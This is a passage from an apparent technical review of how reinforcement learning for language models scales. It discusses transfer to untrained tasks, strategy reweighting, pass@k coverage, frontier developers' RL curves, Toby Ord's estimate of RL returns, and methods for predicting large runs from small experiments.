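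Other results in the same study followed a regular pattern. When Zhao and colleagues increased the number of passes over TinyGSM from one to eight, both the final score and the gain from RL increased. They also tested the 1-billion-parameter models on MATH-500 after RL on the easier word problems. The three models whose pretraining data included OpenMathInstruct2 started at 33 to 35% and gained about 10 percentage points, while the two without it started below 9% and gained 4 to 5. Two model sizes are too few to show whether accuracy follows a single curve through the change of format.

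### Identical mathematics data, opposite changes elsewhere

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, then tested them on 18 benchmarks, four in mathematics and 14 in other areas. Seven of the eight mathematics scores rose, and the other fell by 0.2 points. The size of the gain varied a great deal. On AIME 2024, Qwen's score rose from 14.3% to 33.1%, but Gemma's rose only from 25.9% to 28.4%.

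Outside mathematics, the two models moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14 benchmarks. The clearest cases were:

| Benchmark | Qwen before and after | Gemma before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 and 66.1 | 69.3 and 65.0 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 and 22.7 | 43.3 and 52.6 |
| Science | 42.2 and 46.4 | 36.7 and 32.5 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 and 63.5 | 76.5 and 68.1 |

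Some of the eight are weaker. On HEAD-QA, a test of medical knowledge, both scores changed by less than a point. On GPQA, Gemma's score fell 2.2 points in the main evaluation but only 0.4 when Cheng and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers to each question.

Gemma was already instruction-tuned, while Qwen was a base model, so the two differ in more than model family. This may explain why Qwen gained more in mathematics, and why the two models' scores on ACPBench and MC-TACO moved closer together. It doesn't explain why their scores on ToolUse and Science moved further apart. Running the experiment on the instruction-tuned version of Qwen would show how much of the difference in results is due to the earlier instruction tuning.

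Some changes also have little to do with knowledge. In one ToolUse problem, the model had to request five facts about axolotls. Qwen made the correct call before RL. After RL, it made the same call but then generated a fake tool reply and repeated the request, so the scorer marked the response wrong.

Changing the data mixture affected the direction of score changes much less than changing the base model did. In the Qwen run with 5,000 added coding problems, 13 of the 14 scores outside mathematics moved in the same direction as in the run on mathematics alone. On the remaining benchmark, neither run changed the score by more than 0.2 points. However, the two mixtures were about 90% identical, so this was a much weaker test than the comparison between Qwen and Gemma.

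Supervised fine-tuning did more damage. When Cheng and colleagues trained both models on 40,000 demonstrations from Qwen3-32B, Gemma got worse on all 14 benchmarks outside mathematics and Qwen got worse on ten. The researchers suggest that the demonstrations suited Qwen better because Qwen3-32B belongs to the same model family.

### Reweighting existing strategies

To explain such differences, Cheng and colleagues use the theoretical model behind their scaling curves, in which a policy first selects a strategy and then carries it out. On a new problem x′, the probability of selecting strategy z after training is proportional to

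π₀(z|x′) · ∏ᵢ [π(z|xᵢ)/π₀(z|xᵢ)]^c(x′,xᵢ)

π₀(z|x′) is the probability before training. Each ratio describes how much RL raised or lowered the strategy's probability on training problem xᵢ, and c(x′, xᵢ) describes how much the model's internal features for the two problems overlap. If RL doubles a strategy's probability on a single training problem and the overlap is 1, its weight on the new problem also doubles. If the overlap is zero, nothing changes.

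With a very small KL penalty and enough training, only the strategies with the most support survive, and they keep their original proportions. An invented planning task shows how this can help one model and harm another. Suppose that a policy always carries out its chosen strategy correctly:

| Strategy | Survives mathematics training | Works on the planning task | Probability in model 1 | Probability in model 2 |
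|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set up equations | Yes | No | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Work forward step by step | Yes | Yes | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Try every option | No | Yes | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Guess | No | No | 0.5 | 0.1 |

After training, only the first two strategies remain. Model 1's success rate rises from 40% to 75% (0.3/0.4), while model 2's falls from 60% to 40% (0.2/0.5). The training data, surviving strategies and task are the same for both models, so the opposite changes come entirely from their starting probabilities.

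If this account is right, a developer could in principle predict the direction of change, but would need to know which strategies the training will favour and how much the problems overlap. Cheng and colleagues don't measure the overlap, and they describe the account's agreement with their results as qualitative.

They do provide some direct evidence of reweighting. They used another language model to help sort 16 responses to each of 240 questions by reasoning strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 before RL to 2.66 after. On one coding question, the share of responses using binary search rose from half to all of them after RL.

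About 13% of the responses after RL used a strategy that was absent from the 16 original responses to the same question. The model may have already been able to use these strategies before RL, because a strategy with a 5% chance of appearing in each response has a 44% chance of being absent from all 16. The theory can't rule out that RL created new strategies, since it assumes a fixed list of them. But it does show that reweighting existing strategies is enough to produce gains in one area and losses in another.

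### Coverage with many attempts

Reweighting can also make a policy better on the first attempt and worse over many. Cheng and colleagues cite *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) for evidence that RL improves results at small numbers of attempts but reduces coverage, the share of problems solved at least once, at large numbers. In their own experiments, Cheng and colleagues found this pattern most often in mathematics. On CodeContests, a set of 377 programming problems, the result depended on the data mixture:

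| Attempts | Qwen before RL | After mathematics | After mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.7% | 25.8% | 31.6% |
| 16 | 42.7% | 46.3% | 48.4% |
| 64 | 51.3% | 53.2% | 52.4% |
| 256 | 57.9% | 58.8% | 56.1% |
| 1,024 | 63.1% | 63.7% | 60.5% |

Cheng and colleagues say that adding code completely inverted Qwen's performance on this benchmark, but the differences are small. The model solved 238 problems before RL, 240 after training on mathematics, and 228 after training on mathematics and code. After training on both, it failed 22 problems it had solved before RL and solved 12 it had failed. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in eight.

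Individual problems give better evidence that strategies can disappear. One problem is to sum the differences between all pairs in a long list of numbers. Before training on mathematics and code, the model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and one of its correct programs sorted the list first. After training, every attempt ran out of time. On another problem, the number of correct attempts rose from 0 to 74.

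The changes in AIME coverage were even smaller than the one on CodeContests. After mathematics training, Qwen's coverage fell from 27 to 25 questions on the 2024 test and rose from 23 to 25 on the 2025 test. Three of the four questions behind these changes were answered correctly only one to three times in 1,024 attempts, so a second sample could easily reverse them.

The result is much clearer for BoxNet, a planning task with 100 problems. Gemma solved 16 of them at least once before mathematics training and 30 afterwards, including all of the original 16. Its pass@1 fell from 9.1% to 7.3% because it solved the original problems less often. A developer who tracked only pass@1 would have concluded that the training did harm and missed the large gain over many attempts.

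### Laws for data mixtures

These irregularities concern tasks outside the training data or very large numbers of attempts. For tasks in the mixture, the best evidence that results are predictable is the joint ScaleRL run on mathematics and code, in which each subject's curve followed its forecast. If progress in one subject had interfered with the other, at least one curve should have departed from its forecast. But the run used a single mixture, so it doesn't show how the curves would change with a different share of code.

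Cheng and colleagues fitted separate curves to two data mixtures, one with a small amount of code and one without. On AIME 2024, the fitted ceiling rose from 36.1% to 46.6% when they added code, while the midpoint hardly changed, from 810 to 830 GPU-hours. The log-linear fit was 10% to 70% steeper with code on all five benchmarks they fitted. The code therefore appears to have helped with mathematics, but they had only one run per mixture, so they couldn't measure how much two runs on the same mixture would have differed.

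Unlike *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, which covers pretraining, neither study includes the share of code in its formula, so neither can forecast results for an untested mixture. Two mixtures are also too few to extrapolate from. Coding problems made up 9.4% of Cheng's larger set. If each extra percentage point of code raised the AIME ceiling by the same amount, a mixture that was half code would have a ceiling of 92%. The benefit must level off or reverse at some point, and finding that point would require runs with more code.

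Fitting a scaling law for post-training mixtures would require training models of several sizes on mixtures with different shares of code, with repeated runs to measure the noise. The law would be most useful if the best share were the same at every size, because developers could then find it with a small model. The switch between formats in *Echo Chamber* is a reason to test that assumption.

### Changes of constant, sign and form

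On the trained task, changing the base model or data mixture mostly changes the constants in the scaling curve. Correct rewards helped Qwen, Llama and OLMo models by different amounts, priming allowed Llama to gain as much as Qwen, and adding code made Qwen's curve steeper. A developer can account for these differences by fitting a new curve for each base model and mixture.

On other tasks, the effect of training can switch between gain and loss, which a new fit on the training problems can't reveal. The tutor could match its forecast mathematics score exactly while getting worse at using tools. Detecting this requires testing each ability separately throughout the run.

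But the opposite signs for Qwen and Gemma don't come from a difference in scale, so they don't support the sceptic's argument, which needs results to change with scale. The closest example of such a change on an untrained task comes from Tan and colleagues, whose mathematics training made some of the larger Qwen2.5 models worse at logic puzzles. On the trained task, the closest example is the switch between formats that Zhao and colleagues found. That switch changed how the model solved problems, but the larger model still scored higher.

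## What frontier developers have reported about RL scaling

Frontier developers run the largest RL training but disclose little about it. Several have published plots in which a score rises steadily as RL continues, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that RL scales just as pretraining did. Some critics object that no public scaling law exists for RL at this scale, and others object that the returns are too small for their cost.

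### The published curves

The best-known plot is in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced the reasoning model o1. One panel shows pass@1 on the AIME mathematics competition against the compute used in RL, and the other shows it against inference compute, which the model uses to write its answer. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic and unnumbered, so readers can estimate ratios of compute but not amounts. OpenAI describes the improvement as smooth but gives no formula and no forecast. It also doesn't say how it kept AIME problems out of the training data.

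When it released o3 in April 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that large-scale RL shows the same "more compute = better performance" trend as GPT pretraining. OpenAI had increased both training compute and inference-time reasoning by another order of magnitude, so the gain over o1 reflects both more training and longer reasoning. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's Nat McAleese credited the gain to the larger scale of RL. OpenAI says that o3 also beats o1 at equal cost and latency, which supports his view.

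A plot from the o3 launch video shows o1 and o3 on a single compute axis, which the presenters did not explain. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argues that this axis almost certainly excludes pretraining compute. The earliest version of o1 in the plot has four orders of magnitude less compute than o3 but still scores about 25% on AIME, which would be unlikely if the axis showed total compute. Epoch AI also notes that in the paper on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, accuracy rises roughly log-linearly with training steps.

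Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports log-linear growth in pass@1 and pass@16 on the training data, and a second plot shows accuracy rising smoothly on held-out tasks. Meta concludes that RL made the model more reliable without making its reasoning less diverse. The pass@16 curve supports this for the training problems. Meta reports only accuracy on the held-out tasks, so the plots don't show whether the model also solved a wider range of new problems when given many attempts.

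Meta calls these gains predictable, but the only scaling law it says it fitted was for pretraining, where it used a series of small models to compare recipes. Its RL plots also measure compute in steps, although a step with long responses uses more compute than a step with short ones. Meta penalized long reasoning during training, and on AIME the model first improved by thinking longer, then solved problems with far fewer tokens, then lengthened its answers again. A curve that is straight against the logarithm of steps may therefore bend when steps are replaced with compute.

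OpenAI and Meta published these curves as images without the underlying values, so outside researchers cannot refit them or test whether a sigmoid would fit better than a line. A curve that looks straight could still be part of a sigmoid, because a short stretch of a sigmoid also looks straight.

### What can change along a curve

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on a trillion-parameter reasoning model, describes "log-linear" improvement over many thousands of RL steps. Its plots show pass@1 on AIME 2025, a hard subset of the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. The first two curves come from a run on science, mathematics and competitive programming, and each point on them averages three neighbouring checkpoints. For that run, Microsoft AI removed training problems that matched its reported benchmarks, so those scores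 are better evidence about unseen problems than scores on training data.

The report is unusually open about how the run proceeded. A second plot marks several changes along the same curve:

- Newer pretrained models replaced older ones as the base.
- The limit on response length rose from 8,000 tokens to 128,000, doubling at each stage.
- After some collapses, the developers fine-tuned a base model on roughly a million of the run's own successful responses and resumed RL from there.

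They also improved the algorithm and infrastructure during the run, lowered the learning rate slightly for long responses, and removed the length penalty in the last stage. Restarting from a checkpoint saved before the collapse often didn't work, because the damage was already in the model's parameters many steps before the score fell.

When developers change the recipe during a run, a straight line fitted to the results reflects the returns to both compute and engineering. In Khatri and colleagues' runs, longer responses raised the fitted ceiling, so each increase in Microsoft AI's length limit may have postponed a flattening that a fixed recipe would have shown. Extending the line from the 8,000-token stage would have meant assuming that the developers would keep finding improvements at the same rate, which may be reasonable to expect of a company but isn't part of a scaling law for a recipe.

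Outsiders can't tell how far this applies to the other curves. OpenAI didn't name the base model in either post or say whether the points come from one run or several. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* claims that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all share GPT-4o as their base. If so, the base model didn't change between o1 and o3, but the training problems and the algorithm may have. Epoch AI raises the possibility that better data or algorithms produced most of the progress in reasoning models. The published curves can't rule this out, since a developer that improves its data while increasing its compute would get the same upward line.

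There is probably some selection as well. A company announcing a model has little reason to show the benchmark on which RL stalled.

### Amodei and Patel

In a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Dwarkesh Patel told Amodei that "there's no publicly known scaling law" for RL, in contrast to pretraining. Patel had drawn the same contrast in his December 2025 essay.

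Amodei said that other companies had published results in which scores on mathematics contests rise log-linearly with training time. He said Anthropic sees the same pattern, both in mathematics and on a wide variety of other tasks. He concluded, "We're seeing the same scaling in RL that we saw for pre-training."

Amodei and Patel could both be right. Amodei's evidence concerns how a score changes as training continues. Patel was asking for a public relation that holds across many orders of magnitude, which is what made pretraining laws useful for planning the next model. The curves Amodei cites don't show such a relation, because they lack units or a forecast and cover one model or a pair of related ones. Anthropic may have better internal data, but Amodei gave no axes, numbers or fitted constants in the interview.

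"The same scaling" is also ambiguous. A score that rises log-linearly with compute doesn't follow the power law that pretraining loss does. Both clearly improve steadily each time compute is multiplied, but that is a weaker claim than saying they follow the same law.

Amodei bases his view on a hypothesis he wrote in 2017 that a few inputs matter far more than clever techniques. These include raw compute, the quantity and breadth of data, training time, an objective that can keep scaling, and numerical stability. He expects RL to repeat the history of pretraining, where models generalized poorly when trained on narrow collections of text and much better when trained on a broad sample of the internet. He says RL began with mathematics contests and is now expanding to code and many other tasks.

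The analogy gives a reason to expect broader benefits from broader training, but no estimate of their size. Past curves are also a less certain guide when a developer keeps adding new kinds of tasks, because the data mixture changes along with the compute.

### Ord's estimate

The objection about the size of the returns comes mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord. In October 2025, Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, read values off OpenAI's plots to work out how much RL compute gives the same improvement as a given amount of inference compute. His readings are approximate, and the last column follows from them:

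| Plot | Increase in compute | AIME score | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, inference compute | 100-fold | 20% to 80% | 30 |
| o1, RL compute | 100-fold | 33% to 66% | 16.5 |
| o1 and o3, RL compute | 10,000-fold | 26% to 88% | 15.5 |

The same gain requires about twice as many orders of magnitude of increase in RL compute as in inference compute. Ord concludes that a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute gives the same gain as a 100-fold increase in inference compute, and that a tenfold increase in RL compute is equivalent to about a threefold increase in inference compute.

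Ord checks this rule against comparisons of finished models. o1 needs about three times as many tokens to match o3, which had ten times the RL compute. o3 likewise needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on two benchmarks. This second comparison fits the rule only if GPT-5 had another tenfold increase in RL compute. Ord infers that increase from the pattern, so the comparison isn't an independent test.

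He then converts the result into generations of GPT models, each of which used about 100 times the pretraining compute of the one before. Two earlier estimates, one by Jones from 2021 and one by Epoch AI, suggest that it takes about 1,000 times the inference compute to match 100 times the training compute. In orders of magnitude, the calculation is

2 × 1.5 × 2 = 6

where the first 2 is the size of a GPT generation, 1.5 converts training into inference, and the last 2 converts inference into RL. Six orders of magnitude is a million-fold increase in RL compute for a gain similar to one GPT generation.

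This had not yet been a problem, because RL started with so little compute. In Ord's illustration, if RL grows from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, total training compute rises by only about 9%. But a chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. From that point, a tenfold increase in RL compute raises the total 5.5-fold, from 2 units to 11. A million-fold increase would take a million data centres the size of xAI's, which had 200,000 GPUs. Ord expected frontier developers to get perhaps one more tenfold increase before further gains from scaling RL required large increases in total training compute.

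### Replies to the estimate

The million-fold figure is sensitive to its inputs because they multiply in the exponent. It would be 10,000 if the conversion from training to inference were 1 instead of 1.5, and 100 million if the conversion were 2. One of the two sources for the 1.5 is a study of agents playing board games, whose result may not carry over to language models answering mathematics questions. The factor of two between RL and inference has firmer support, but only on AIME and for OpenAI's models.

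Comparing slopes on a bounded score is also risky because gains shrink near the limit, as they did on the easy chess puzzles. One check is to convert the scores to log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which turns a simple S-shaped curve into a straight line. Each tenfold increase in inference compute then adds 1.39, while each tenfold increase in RL compute adds 0.69 in the o1 plot and 0.76 in the combined one. The inference slope is still about twice the RL slope, so the limit on scores doesn't undermine the comparison.

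The gain of "15 points per tenfold increase" may not generalize to other starting scores. If a tenfold increase in RL always adds 0.76 to the log odds, it raises a score of 50% to 68%, but a score of 10% only to 19% and a score of 88% only to 94%. Microsoft AI reports a final score of 97.0% on AIME 2025, so further RL can add at most three points.

A more serious difficulty is that RL teaches models to write longer answers, so the RL curve already includes some of the effect of inference compute. Ord makes this point himself. In his example, RL improved the model somewhat at a fixed answer length, but much more of the gain came from enabling it to use answers about 30 times longer. He considers this bad news because the developer pays for longer answers every time someone uses the model.

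Ord's comparison of RL with inference compute works best where both can reach the same score, but RL is most valuable where inference compute alone can't. Suppose a model without RL levels off at 40% on some test however long it thinks, and RL raises that limit to 80%. No increase in inference compute would then match the effect of RL, so an exchange rate between them would be meaningless. Ord acknowledges that some combinations of model and benchmark level off below 80%.

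Longer responses may also explain part of the shallow slope. If the average response length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of the steps, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. If the score rises with the logarithm of steps, its slope against the logarithm of compute is then half what it would be with responses of constant length. Meta's length penalty and Microsoft AI's gradual increase in the response length limit both keep responses shorter during part of training, though a model limited to short responses may learn less from each step.

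Ord also links the poor returns to how little information RL provides, which he puts at less than a ten-thousandth of what next-token prediction provides for the same compute. This disadvantage could explain a shallower slope only if it grew during training, as it does when responses lengthen and each still earns a single reward. If RL instead needed k times as much compute at every stage, then log(kC) = log k + log C, and the whole curve would move sideways without changing its steepness.

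### Predictable returns and large returns

Patel questions whether anyone can forecast what more RL will bring, while Ord questions whether it brings enough. Evidence on one question doesn't settle the other. If every tenfold increase in compute added exactly half a point to a score, the gains would follow a scaling law perfectly but be very small. A new data mixture could also add 20 points that nobody predicted.

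Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that plots with logarithmic compute axes look like healthy, steady progress even though each equal gain requires exponentially more compute. If a run gains 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute, the first 15 points beyond some amount of compute C require an extra 9C, and the next 15 require another 90C. A smoother line would make the forecast better but wouldn't reduce the compute required. Pretraining also has diminishing returns, so they alone don't set RL apart.

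Ord's argument depends on the returns to RL being predictable. OpenAI's plots show the trend over at most four orders of magnitude, and Ord extends it by another six. His million-fold figure is only as reliable as that trend. If returns can't be forecast, they could turn out better or worse than he expects.

Whether returns are large also depends on what the developer would otherwise pay. A commenter on *o1 a technical primer*, a LessWrong post, notes that the two axes in OpenAI's o1 plot probably cover very different amounts of compute, because a company can spend tens of millions of dollars on training once but not on each answer. Ord's exchange rate compares multiples of compute, but a tenfold increase in a small one-off cost can be a better deal than a threefold increase in a large recurring one.

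His own numbers can be used to calculate when this stops being true. Suppose training costs T in total when RL and pretraining use equal compute, and running the model over its lifetime costs D. Using ten times as much RL adds 4.5T, while getting the same improvement from answers three times as long adds 2D. RL is therefore cheaper if D is more than 2.25T, assuming the extra RL doesn't also lengthen the answers. The next tenfold increase in RL adds 45T, so D must be more than 22.5T for RL to be cheaper.

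Improvement would also slow. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that RL compute could grow tenfold every few months only until it reached the scale of the largest training runs, perhaps within a year. It would then grow about fourfold a year, along with total training compute. If each tenfold increase adds 15 points on a test like AIME, scores would rise 15 points every few months at first, then about nine points a year.

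## Which regularities could link small experiments to frontier training

Between a small experiment and a frontier run, the developer of the mathematics tutor will change the base model, and probably the problem set, the response length and the batch size too. A regularity helps only if it survives those changes. Five candidates have some evidence behind them:

| Candidate | What it predicts | What must stay fixed | Hardest test so far |
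|---|---|---|---|
| Law for a frozen recipe | Later scores in the same run | Recipe, base model and data mixture | RL runs extended to two or three times the fitted compute |
| Constants predicted from the base model | RL curve of a new base model | Recipe, RL problems and pretraining corpus | A chess model 3.4 times the size of the next largest |
| Preserved rankings | Which option does best at full size | Everything except model size and the options compared | Pretraining data from 150 million to 1 billion parameters, fine-tuning data from 1.5 to 7 billion |
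| Measurements before RL | Which fine-tuned model does best after RL | Base model and RL stage | Models with 8 and 12 billion parameters, on mathematics |
| Predictors learned from past runs | The rest of a new run | The kind of training | Pretraining runs of models with up to 12 billion parameters |

### Recipes that change by rule

Khatri and colleagues held every setting constant when they extrapolated their sigmoid. Shen and colleagues varied the base model and predicted the level and slope of the RL curve from pretraining loss and tokens, but they also used only one recipe. A setting that works well on a small budget can be inefficient on a large one, so a developer may do better to fix a rule for changing each setting with scale.

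Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, looked for such a rule for dividing up the responses that a policy writes during RL. They measure compute as the total number of responses,

C = P · n · M

where P is the number of problems in a batch, n the number of responses to each problem and M the number of updates. With 32 problems per batch, a budget of about a million responses pays for 4,096 updates with 8 responses per problem, or 64 updates with 512. More responses make each update less noisy and more likely to include a rare success. More updates give the policy more chances to build on what it has learned.

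The experiments used GRPO on an easy set of mathematics problems, which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already solved in 30 to 60% of attempts, and a hard set, which it solved in at most one attempt out of 16. On both sets, the best number of responses per problem, n, rose with the budget and then levelled off, and an S-shaped curve fitted the relation on logarithmic axes. On the easy set, the best n levelled off at 512, and values up to 2,048 brought no further improvement. On the hard set, it levelled off earlier, because a large n uses many responses on problems that still give the policy nothing to learn from.

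On easy problems, a larger n mainly raised the share that the policy solved in all four attempts, while on hard problems it mainly raised the share solved at least once in four attempts.

Two other models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, also did better with larger groups of responses than with groups of 8 at high budgets, but the best group size (n) was different. On easy problems, both models' validation scores had levelled off or fallen by n = 128. The best n also depended on the size of the problem set, and stopped rising at 256 when there were 500 training problems instead of 6,000. A developer could therefore plan to increase n with the budget, but would need a few runs on the new model and problems to find out where to stop.

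The other settings needed their own rules. Cheng and colleagues raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, so a batch eight times larger got a rate 2.8 times higher. This worked better than keeping the rate constant or raising it in proportion to batch size. A KL penalty and an entropy bonus helped on the easy set but destabilized training on the hard one, so a recipe chosen using only easy problems would have failed on hard ones.

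This rule may transfer better than a forecast of the score, because a roughly right setting is often good enough. When Zheng and colleagues overestimated the best model size for a game by 31%, performance dropped only slightly. But the three language models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the S-shaped curve describes budgets the researchers had already measured. A harder test would be to fit the curve at small budgets and use it to set n for a much larger one.

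### Preserved rankings

In May 2026, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested whether data choices made with a small model suit a larger one. They started from a pool of 90,000 instruction examples. A data recipe, in their sense, is an ordered series of steps that filter, mix or deduplicate the pool to leave a training set. They searched for good data recipes with Qwen2.5-1.5B, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on seven of the resulting sets. The scores are averages over four benchmarks:

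| Data recipe | Score at 1.5 billion | Rank | Score at 7 billion | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.96 | 2 | 51.92 | 1 |
| 2 | 42.23 | 1 | 51.90 | 2 |
| 3 | 36.29 | 4 | 51.76 | 3 |
| 4 | 34.79 | 5 | 50.33 | 4 |
| 5 | 39.06 | 3 | 49.22 | 5 |
| 6 | 25.74 | 7 | 44.54 | 6 |
| 7 | 25.90 | 6 | 39.47 | 7 |

Six of the data recipes moved by one place and one moved by two, so the squared differences in rank add up to 10. The Spearman rank correlation is

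ρ = 1 − 6 · 10 / (7 · 48) ≈ 0.82

With only seven data recipes, a rough 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.97. Much of the agreement also comes from recipes 6 and 7, which did much worse than the others at both sizes. Among the other five, the correlation is 0.6.

Counting pairs of data recipes is more informative. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's scores put 17 of the 21 pairs in the same order as the 7-billion-parameter model's. Two of the four mismatches were near ties on the small model, with gaps of less than 0.3 points. The other two involve recipe 5, which led recipes 3 and 4 by 2.8 and 4.3 points on the small model but trailed them by 2.5 and 1.1 on the large one. When Wu and colleagues repeated the random step of one recipe with three seeds on the small model, the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. Recipe 5's fall is therefore probably not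 noise, although the large model's runs were not repeated.

The recipe that won on the small model scored only 0.02 points below the best recipe at 7 billion parameters. The size of the gaps between recipes on the small model was a much worse guide to the large one. Data recipe 3 was almost six points behind the winner on the small model and level with it on the large one, while recipes 6 and 7 tied on the small model and differed by five points on the large one. The experiment involved no RL, and both models belong to one family. Wu and colleagues treat transfer between sizes as an approximate signal that still needs checking on the larger model.

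*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) ran a much larger test of the same idea in pretraining, using 25 collections of text and 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds each. It compared every pair of collections by the models' scores on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. In about 80% of pairs, the collection that did better at 150 million parameters also did better at 1 billion, almost the same as the 17 out of 21 for fine-tuning data. Because the number of training tokens grew in proportion to model size, a 150-million-parameter run takes about 2% of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter run.

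They also tried eight ways of fitting a scaling law to each collection and extrapolating it to the target size. None led to better decisions than the simple ranking for the same compute. A fit requires runs at several sizes, and extrapolation magnifies their noise, as with the one-point error in recipe Y's measurements. A ranking at one size can't show that two curves will cross, but over this range the ability to look for crossings evidently didn't make up for the extra runs and noise.

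How well small models predicted the rankings depended heavily on the benchmark. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, they could rank the collections with five orders of magnitude less compute than the target runs. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, rankings were little better than chance until the 1-billion runs themselves were under way. Predictions from small models improved when answers were scored by the probability the model gave to the correct answer instead of by accuracy. With such scores, Magnusson and colleagues correctly predicted the order of over 80% of the pairs on several benchmarks, including two coding tests, using 0.01% of the target compute.

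Rankings of training algorithms may be less stable than rankings of data, as the reversals in Li's March 2026 comparison suggest. Tuning may be one reason. *DataDecide* used published rules to adjust batch size and learning rate to model size, whereas Li used one learning rate throughout. Algorithms may also depend on these settings more than data does.

### Measurements before RL

A developer can also measure the full-size model after supervised fine-tuning, before paying for RL. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) found that relying on the model's score, the obvious measurement, can lead to the wrong choice.

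Researchers fine-tuned models on worked mathematical solutions, varying the number of examples, the number of passes through them and the types of solution. They then trained each resulting model with GRPO, repeating the RL at least four times, and averaged pass@1 over seven mathematics benchmarks. The experiments took more than a million GPU-hours.

Two ways of raising the score during fine-tuning led to lower scores after RL. Eight passes through the same examples took four times as much compute as two and gave a higher score before RL, but a visibly lower one afterward. Training on the shortest solutions raised the score faster than training on a random sample, since short solutions resemble what the model already writes, but the models trained on them scored lower after RL. In one set of Llama models, the score after fine-tuning accounted for only 43% of the variation in the score after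 RL.

Two other measurements did better. One is the loss on held-out solutions from the fine-tuning data, which starts to rise when the model has repeated its examples too often. The other is pass@64. To estimate it, Kang and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each problem and calculated

pass@64 = 1 − (256 − c choose 64) / (256 choose 64)

where c is the number of correct answers. This is the chance that 64 answers picked at random from the 256 include a correct one. A problem with four correct answers has a pass@1 of 0.016 and a pass@64 of 0.69, so pass@64 registers abilities that an average score barely shows.

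The table gives the rank correlation of each measurement with pass@1 after RL:

| What varied in fine-tuning | Model | pass@1 | Held-out loss | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and passes | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

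The last two rows have no loss entries because each choice of examples has its own validation set, and losses on different sets aren't comparable.

Forecasting the score itself was harder. Kang and colleagues fitted a straight line to the RL results of a random half of the models, used it to predict the other half's results, and repeated this for 100 random splits. For the Mistral models trained with different numbers of examples and passes, predictions from pass@64 had an average R² of 0.57, with wide variation between splits, compared with 0.79 for predictions from held-out loss.

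The method has little to offer for the third model, Qwen3-4B. Fine-tuning on more examples substantially raised its score before RL, but its score after RL was about the same in every case, so there was almost nothing to rank. Kang and colleagues left it out of the quantitative comparison. They studied only mathematics and GRPO.

These measurements reduce the number of RL runs needed, but the developer still has to fine-tune every candidate at full size. If pass@64 after fine-tuning followed its own scaling law, a developer could measure it on small models and forecast it for a large one. Kang and colleagues compared candidates only within each model, so their results don't test whether it does.

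### Coverage

Pass@64 probably works as a predictor because RL can reinforce only correct answers that the policy samples often enough. Suppose the policy solves a problem in one attempt out of 1,000. A group of 16 responses then has only a 1.6% chance of including a correct one, so GRPO usually learns nothing from the problem. With 512 responses, the chance rises to 40%. If fine-tuning had left the policy with a 5% success rate, a group of 16 would include a correct response more than half the time.

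Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, give this idea an exact form. Let π* be a policy that answers well and π₀ the starting model. Their coverage profile is

Cov(N) = P( π*(y)/π₀(y) ≥ N )

where y is a response sampled from π*. It is the share of good responses that the starting model makes at least N times too rare, so a lower value is better. If π* gives an answer half of the time and π₀ gives it 1% of the time, the ratio is 50 and the answer counts as covered for N = 100. At 0.1%, the ratio is 500 and it doesn't.

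For best-of-n sampling, the paper proves that the reward lost by using about N samples is proportional to Cov(N), up to constant factors. Good coverage is therefore necessary and sufficient for best-of-n to work well. The abstract extends this claim to post-training in general, but the proof is for best-of-n. For RL methods like GRPO, the paper says only that some form of coverage "is thought to be necessary". The title refers to a further result, that training on next-token prediction tends to produce good coverage of the training data.

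The theory also explains why pretraining loss can be a poor guide. Loss reflects an average over responses, while coverage depends on the responses to which the model gives far too little probability. Chen and colleagues prove that

Cov(N) ≤ KL / (log N − 1)

where KL is the divergence of π₀ from π* over whole responses. It usually grows with length. At 0.01 nats per token, a response of 1,000 tokens has a divergence of 10 nats, and for N = 1,000 the bound is 10/5.9, or 1.7. Since no probability exceeds 1, the bound is useless here. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, divergence fell throughout training while coverage sometimes got worse, and for large N coverage was the better predictor of pass@N.

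Outside such experiments, nobody knows π* exactly, so developers can't calculate coverage directly. Pass@N on problems with known answers is a practical substitute.

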